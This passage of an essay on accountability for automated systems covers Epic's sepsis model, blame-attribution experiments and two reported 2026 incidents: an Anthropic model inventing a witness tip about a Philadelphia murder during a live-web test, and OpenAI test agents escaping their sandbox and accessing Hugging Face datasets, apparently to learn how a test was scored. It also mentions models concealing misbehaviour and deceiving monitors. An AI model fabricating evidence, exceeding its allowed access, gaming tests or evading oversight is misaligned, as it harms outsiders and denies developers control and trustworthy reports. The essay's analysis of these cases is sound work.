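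The consequences for Epic mostly affected its product and reputation. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company disputed the findings. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

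That advice puts more of the work, and arguably more of the responsibility, on the hospitals. Hundreds of them had adopted the original model, and each could have run it in the background for a few months and compared its alerts with what happened to patients. But a small hospital might lack the staff for this, and the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily examine it. Singh called for more regulation of such software and for models that outsiders can test. A good accuracy figure was enough to make hospitals trust Epic's model too much, even without a claim that it thought like a doctor.

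### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about a real murder. An automated test required it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

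Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company admits that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. That gap largely explains the failure, and anyone who asked what could happen when a model practises tasks on live websites would have seen it.

The instructions were only part of the problem, because a person given the same list would almost certainly have known not to invent evidence about a murder. Nobody can list every forbidden action for a system that can use any web page, so Anthropic was also relying on the model to recognise what the list left out. The Epic model didn't need that judgement because it could only produce a score.

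The practical harm was small because the police site marked the tip as spam and it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic was lucky, since it had no control over the spam filter. A convincing tip could have wasted investigators' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police also mentioned "real victims, grieving families".

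Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and the police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay was therefore a failure to monitor the test, not a decision to keep quiet. Anthropic says it notified the police on 8 October and was finishing a technical review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

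The company disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing how it trains its models. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent checks. Philadelphia's police could not have traced the tip to an AI company on their own, because the model had left the name and contact fields blank.

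Both sides treated Anthropic as answerable. The police addressed their demands to Anthropic and to "technology companies" in general, and Anthropic did not suggest that Claude should take the blame. It did describe something like the model's state of mind. Bot Mutiny quotes its view that Claude was apparently just producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone". A model that sets out to deceive would need a different fix from one that doesn't distinguish an exercise from a real report, but the difference doesn't matter to the police, who received the same false statement either way.

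### The Hugging Face break-in

In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges that the incident involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it believed they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

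OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued the company on 16 November. An AI safety group had already brought its own case over the break-in, as ABC News reported in October.

California mainly claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its way of developing models is a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court found 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every person who received a misleading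 statement as a separate violation, and because OpenAI has so many users, the method of counting could affect the total more than the penalty rate does.

California's case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly. Incidents before July would help to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in, while undisclosed incidents from any date could help to show that it misled the public, if its public statements implied there were fewer.

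In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also points to the detailed reports OpenAI has published since July, including independent ones, and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable, but it may not help in court. If every major lab knew that agents could behave this way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The later safeguards show that OpenAI responded, but they don't show that it had been careful enough beforehand.

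Pusateri's reply does not blame the agents, a defence that AB 316 rules out anyway. Bonta, for the state, describes models that cheat on tasks, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. He uses this description to increase OpenAI's responsibility, because a developer that knows its models can deceive a monitor has more reason to contain them. People who think that a reasoning AI shares the blame might expect the same description to reduce the company's responsibility. A court could accept Bonta's argument without deciding whether the models really reason or intend anything, since the risk to outsiders would be the same either way.

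### Was there really nobody to blame?

In each of these cases, people could find an organisation that could answer for the system. Australia's government ran Robodebt, Epic built the sepsis model and hospitals used it, and Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their own systems. If there is a responsibility gap, it concerns individuals.

The best-documented example, Robodebt, involved no AI. A finding against two officials came more than ten years after the scheme began. Many people had each handled part of the scheme, ministers relied on departments, and officials did not act on warnings. The anti-corruption body's initial refusal to investigate added to the delay. The technology had little to do with it, since anyone could have checked the calculations by hand.

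Those responsible failed in a different way each time. The Australian government received clear warnings about Robodebt and carried on. Epic checked its model against a measure that did not match what doctors needed, and many hospitals accepted the result. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the tip because it did not look closely enough at its own test. California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and telling the public too little, and a court has not yet ruled on whether that is true. Better evidence about whether these systems reason would not have corrected any of these failures. A worked example would have exposed Robodebt's mistake, and a trial on local patients would have exposed Epic's.

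The break-in comes closest to the problem Matthias described, because OpenAI probably could not have predicted that its agents would attack this company. But California does not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted the target, because the state argues that OpenAI knew its agents sometimes escaped its control and should have prepared for that.

### What changes as systems become more general

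The more general a system is, the harder it is to check in advance. A single example is enough to show that income averaging is wrong. Testing the sepsis model required data on thousands of patients whose outcomes were known, but the test was straightforward once researchers had that data. No such test covers an agent with internet access, so its developer has to limit what the agent can reach and monitor what it does. Controls of this kind failed in the two incidents of July 2026.

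The people affected also differ between cases. Robodebt's victims were dealing with the government that ran it, and the hospitals had chosen to buy Epic's model. Philadelphia's police and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. They could not have read the instructions, asked for a trial or refused to use the system, so they depended on the developer to be careful beforehand and honest afterwards.

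The developer also tends to hold the evidence. People who received Robodebt letters knew something was wrong and could compare the letters with their payslips. The police had an anonymous message in a spam folder, and only Anthropic's records could show where it came from. California faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in its complaint about undisclosed incidents, since it learned the higher number from OpenAI.

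Four cases can't establish a trend, especially as they come from two countries and became known partly because they were unusual. So far, accountability has not been slower for the more general systems. Anthropic published its report within three months of the false tip, and California sued OpenAI within four months of the break-in. The agents also did far less damage than Robodebt, the simplest of the four systems and the one that took longest to put right.

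## Does believing that AI reasons change how people use it and whom they blame?

Most people who use AI, or judge it after something goes wrong, decide whether it reasons without seeing any of the evidence. A loan officer who thinks the bank's model reasons may check its recommendations less carefully, and an applicant who thinks so may blame the model instead of the bank. Researchers have seldom tested the effect of this belief directly. Instead, they have varied how much a machine decides for itself, how humanlike its description is, and whether people see its written reasoning.

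### Who chose the method

What the machine chose has the clearest effect on blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about a user whose AI system stole from bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. They rated the user's blame and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

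| What the AI chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user told it to hack bank accounts for money | 87 | 47 |
| The method; the user only told it to make money | 50 | 74 |
| Both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People shifted blame to the AI once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal too made no further difference. But the user's conduct also changed between versions, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request, so the AI's independence can't explain the whole shift.

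In another experiment, a person who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders got a blame score of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders. Participants seem to have thought that only a person could refuse. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. They held the developer strongly responsible even though the AI had chosen to steal.

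### Giving the machine a personality

Describing a machine as humanlike has a weaker effect, and the studies conflict. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) told 101 people about an AI system that let a three-year-old watch violent cartoons. Some were told that the system was called Tony, made intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar, while others were given a plain description. Participants then divided responsibility among five parties. They assigned 10.2% to Tony, compared with 5.8% to the plainly described system. The company's share was 23.2% in the Tony version and 29.5% in the plain one.

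Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation. They were statistically significant only because Joo used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The reduction in blame for the company also depended on the rating format. When 163 other people rated each party separately, they again blamed a humanlike AI more, but they did not blame the company less. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

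A larger and more recent experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little or no effect of wording. It analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read one of two versions of a text, several pages long, about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive for the rankings of the user and the AI.

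The rankings may also be insensitive to changes in opinion. A separate group read warnings about catastrophic AI risks and became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed either.

Joo gave a personality to the machine that participants were judging, while Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general articles and then asked about unrelated incidents. Newspaper articles that describe AI as "thinking" probably do little to shift blame in a particular case, but a company that gives its product a name and a character might shift some.

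### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

An AI system can't pay compensation, so a court has to divide any fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

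The AI's share of the blame often did not all go to the company that deployed it. In 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of that share. Much of this came from rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 100%, but in 27% the victim or user gained more blame than rescaling explains.

One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, this change would cut the payment from $90,000 to $75,000. Blaming a machine can therefore cost the victim money, although the study doesn't prove that it did so here. Every juror started with the AI as an option, so nobody knows how they would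 have divided the fault if they had never been able to blame it.

Jurors who saw their everyday AI tools as more humanlike were barely more likely to blame the AI in these cases. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and both could be zero. One juror gave an AI system 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Someone could make that complaint about what the system did without believing that it has a mind.

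### Does written reasoning persuade people of wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from a model, four of them wrong, and earned money for correctly judging which were right. Each group had 25 people.

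| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

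More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged correctly only 56% of the time. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time. Feeling that they had followed the steps was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with a model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed.

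Readers are also poor at telling which steps influenced a model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from models' reasoning about school mathematics and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty graduates tried to pick the influential sentence from four options across 50 such questions. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen3's.

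In one example, the sentence that led a model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have moved on to something else. A reader would naturally guess that the cause was an earlier sentence that mentioned 60 metres. The test therefore measures whether readers can predict what leads a model to write its next sentence. Someone could fail it and still tell whether an argument is valid, which is what the loan officer mostly needs to do.

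### How well reviewers catch errors

Professionals often follow wrong advice on cases they could have judged correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and a hospital would probably notice one that was wrong so often. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, because reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

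Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a model's wrong advice swayed physicians' diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes another randomised study, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

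In the most relevant experiment for the bank, run in 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some decided alone, while others had advice from an AI system that used gender and nationality or from one that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned them that the first could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed both equally often. Advice from the system that ignored gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

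Evidence from public services is mixed on whether people correct an algorithm's bad advice. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who did. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The child welfare experts may have done better because they knew things about the families that the algorithm did not.

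### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the person nearest to it, however little control they had. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the organisations behind it, at a person's expense.

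Nguyen and colleagues see a similarity to their own result, in which users took on blame that jurors had first given to the machine. The interviews in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) show how this can happen. Many participants who considered scenarios of AI misbehaviour blamed the user for not understanding the system's limits, or for not switching it off or trying another one. One said, "You can always just walk away". A bank officer can't walk away from a model that the bank chose and requires the officer to use.

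It is fair to blame the officer only if they had a realistic chance to catch the model's mistake. An officer who reviews a hundred files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. That might be enough to check a salaried applicant with steady payments, but not to reconstruct a year of seasonal earnings from bank statements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. The bank should therefore allow more time for unusual files. HIIG, a German research institute, also concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

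The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as the bank statements, the applicant's account of their work, and the model's record on similar applicants. A longer explanation from the same model might only be more persuasive. If nobody has told the officer that the training data contained few people with irregular work, the officer has no particular reason to doubt this recommendation.

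People with formal authority to overrule an AI have to be able to use it in practice. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. An officer who is allowed to overrule the model will still learn to agree with it if they have to justify every disagreement to a manager but never have to justify agreeing.

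Even an officer with enough time, information and authority may miss an error that most careful people would miss. The bank could find out how often officers miss errors by occasionally inserting files with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If officers usually catch nine out of ten of these, one who approves an obvious mistake without reading the file deserves some blame. If they usually catch two out of ten, the review doesn't work, and the managers who keep relying on it are more at fault than the officer. The Parliament Magazine piece argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

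### "It decided" and "it is only a tool"

Organisations can use either view of AI to avoid blame. In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center drew up a list of staff to receive its first Covid vaccines. Joo recounts that only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating Covid patients, received doses, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The hospital's leaders apologised but attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". But people had chosen to use the method, and anyone who read the list could have seen that it left out almost all the residents. Air Canada went further when it implied that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

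The opposite claim can protect a developer. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, argued that its clients made the actual lending decisions, although a bank that relied on SCHUFA's secret method couldn't foresee when a score would be wrong. The argument failed, as Air Canada's did.

The argument is stronger for a simple tool. A carpenter can see how a hammer works and is normally responsible for what it hits. A developer that sells an agent for its ability to choose its own methods can't fairly treat it like a hammer when it chooses a harmful method the user had no reason to expect.

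In the loan case, the bank could say that the model decided, and the vendor could say that its model only makes recommendations. Together, these claims could leave the applicant with nobody to complain to. Experiments suggest that neither claim would convince everyone. Even when Joo described the AI as humanlike, participants blamed the company more than twice as much as the AI. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study still blamed the developer of an AI system that chose to steal.

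### Should people stop saying that AI thinks?

Some researchers want people to avoid words such as "thinks" and "decides" for AI. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues reviewed the arguments about describing AI in human terms and listed 21 concerns. They point out that even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. Readers may then expect it to have beliefs and intentions, as speakers usually do.

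Technical terms can mislead too. In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues object to "chain of thought" because it suggests that the text contains the whole reasoning process. They also object to "scratchpad" because a person's notes supplement memory, while a model carries only its written tokens from one step to the next.

The main argument for keeping mental words is that they help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the best way to predict it. When METR wrote that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying to learn how their test was scored, the description gave engineers a good reason to protect the grading code, which a list of the agents' parameters would not have helped them do.

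The experiments also weaken the case for a ban. Hou and colleagues found almost no immediate effect of such wording, and they cite an earlier experiment in which it did not change people's overall trust in AI products. Years of exposure might have an effect that one session can't show. But Freire and colleagues suggest that fluent text itself leads people to perceive a mind, much as they see faces in clouds, and may do so even when they know it comes from a computer. If so, changing how journalists write about chatbots would not remove the main cause.

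Freire and colleagues recommend descriptions that match what a system has been shown to do. Someone at the bank could say that the model "changes its recommendation when the file mentions seasonal work" instead of saying that it "understands seasonal work". The recommended description predicts just as much, and a colleague can check it. Saying that "the model is trying to raise its score" is also acceptable if tests support what that description predicts.

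There is a better case for avoiding sentences that hide who acted. Hou and colleagues used two versions of a passage, one describing recommendation systems as influencing what people buy and the other describing companies as using those systems to influence people. Likewise, "the bank refused the loan on the model's recommendation" is more accurate than "the model refused the loan", and the applicant can learn from it whom to ask for an explanation.
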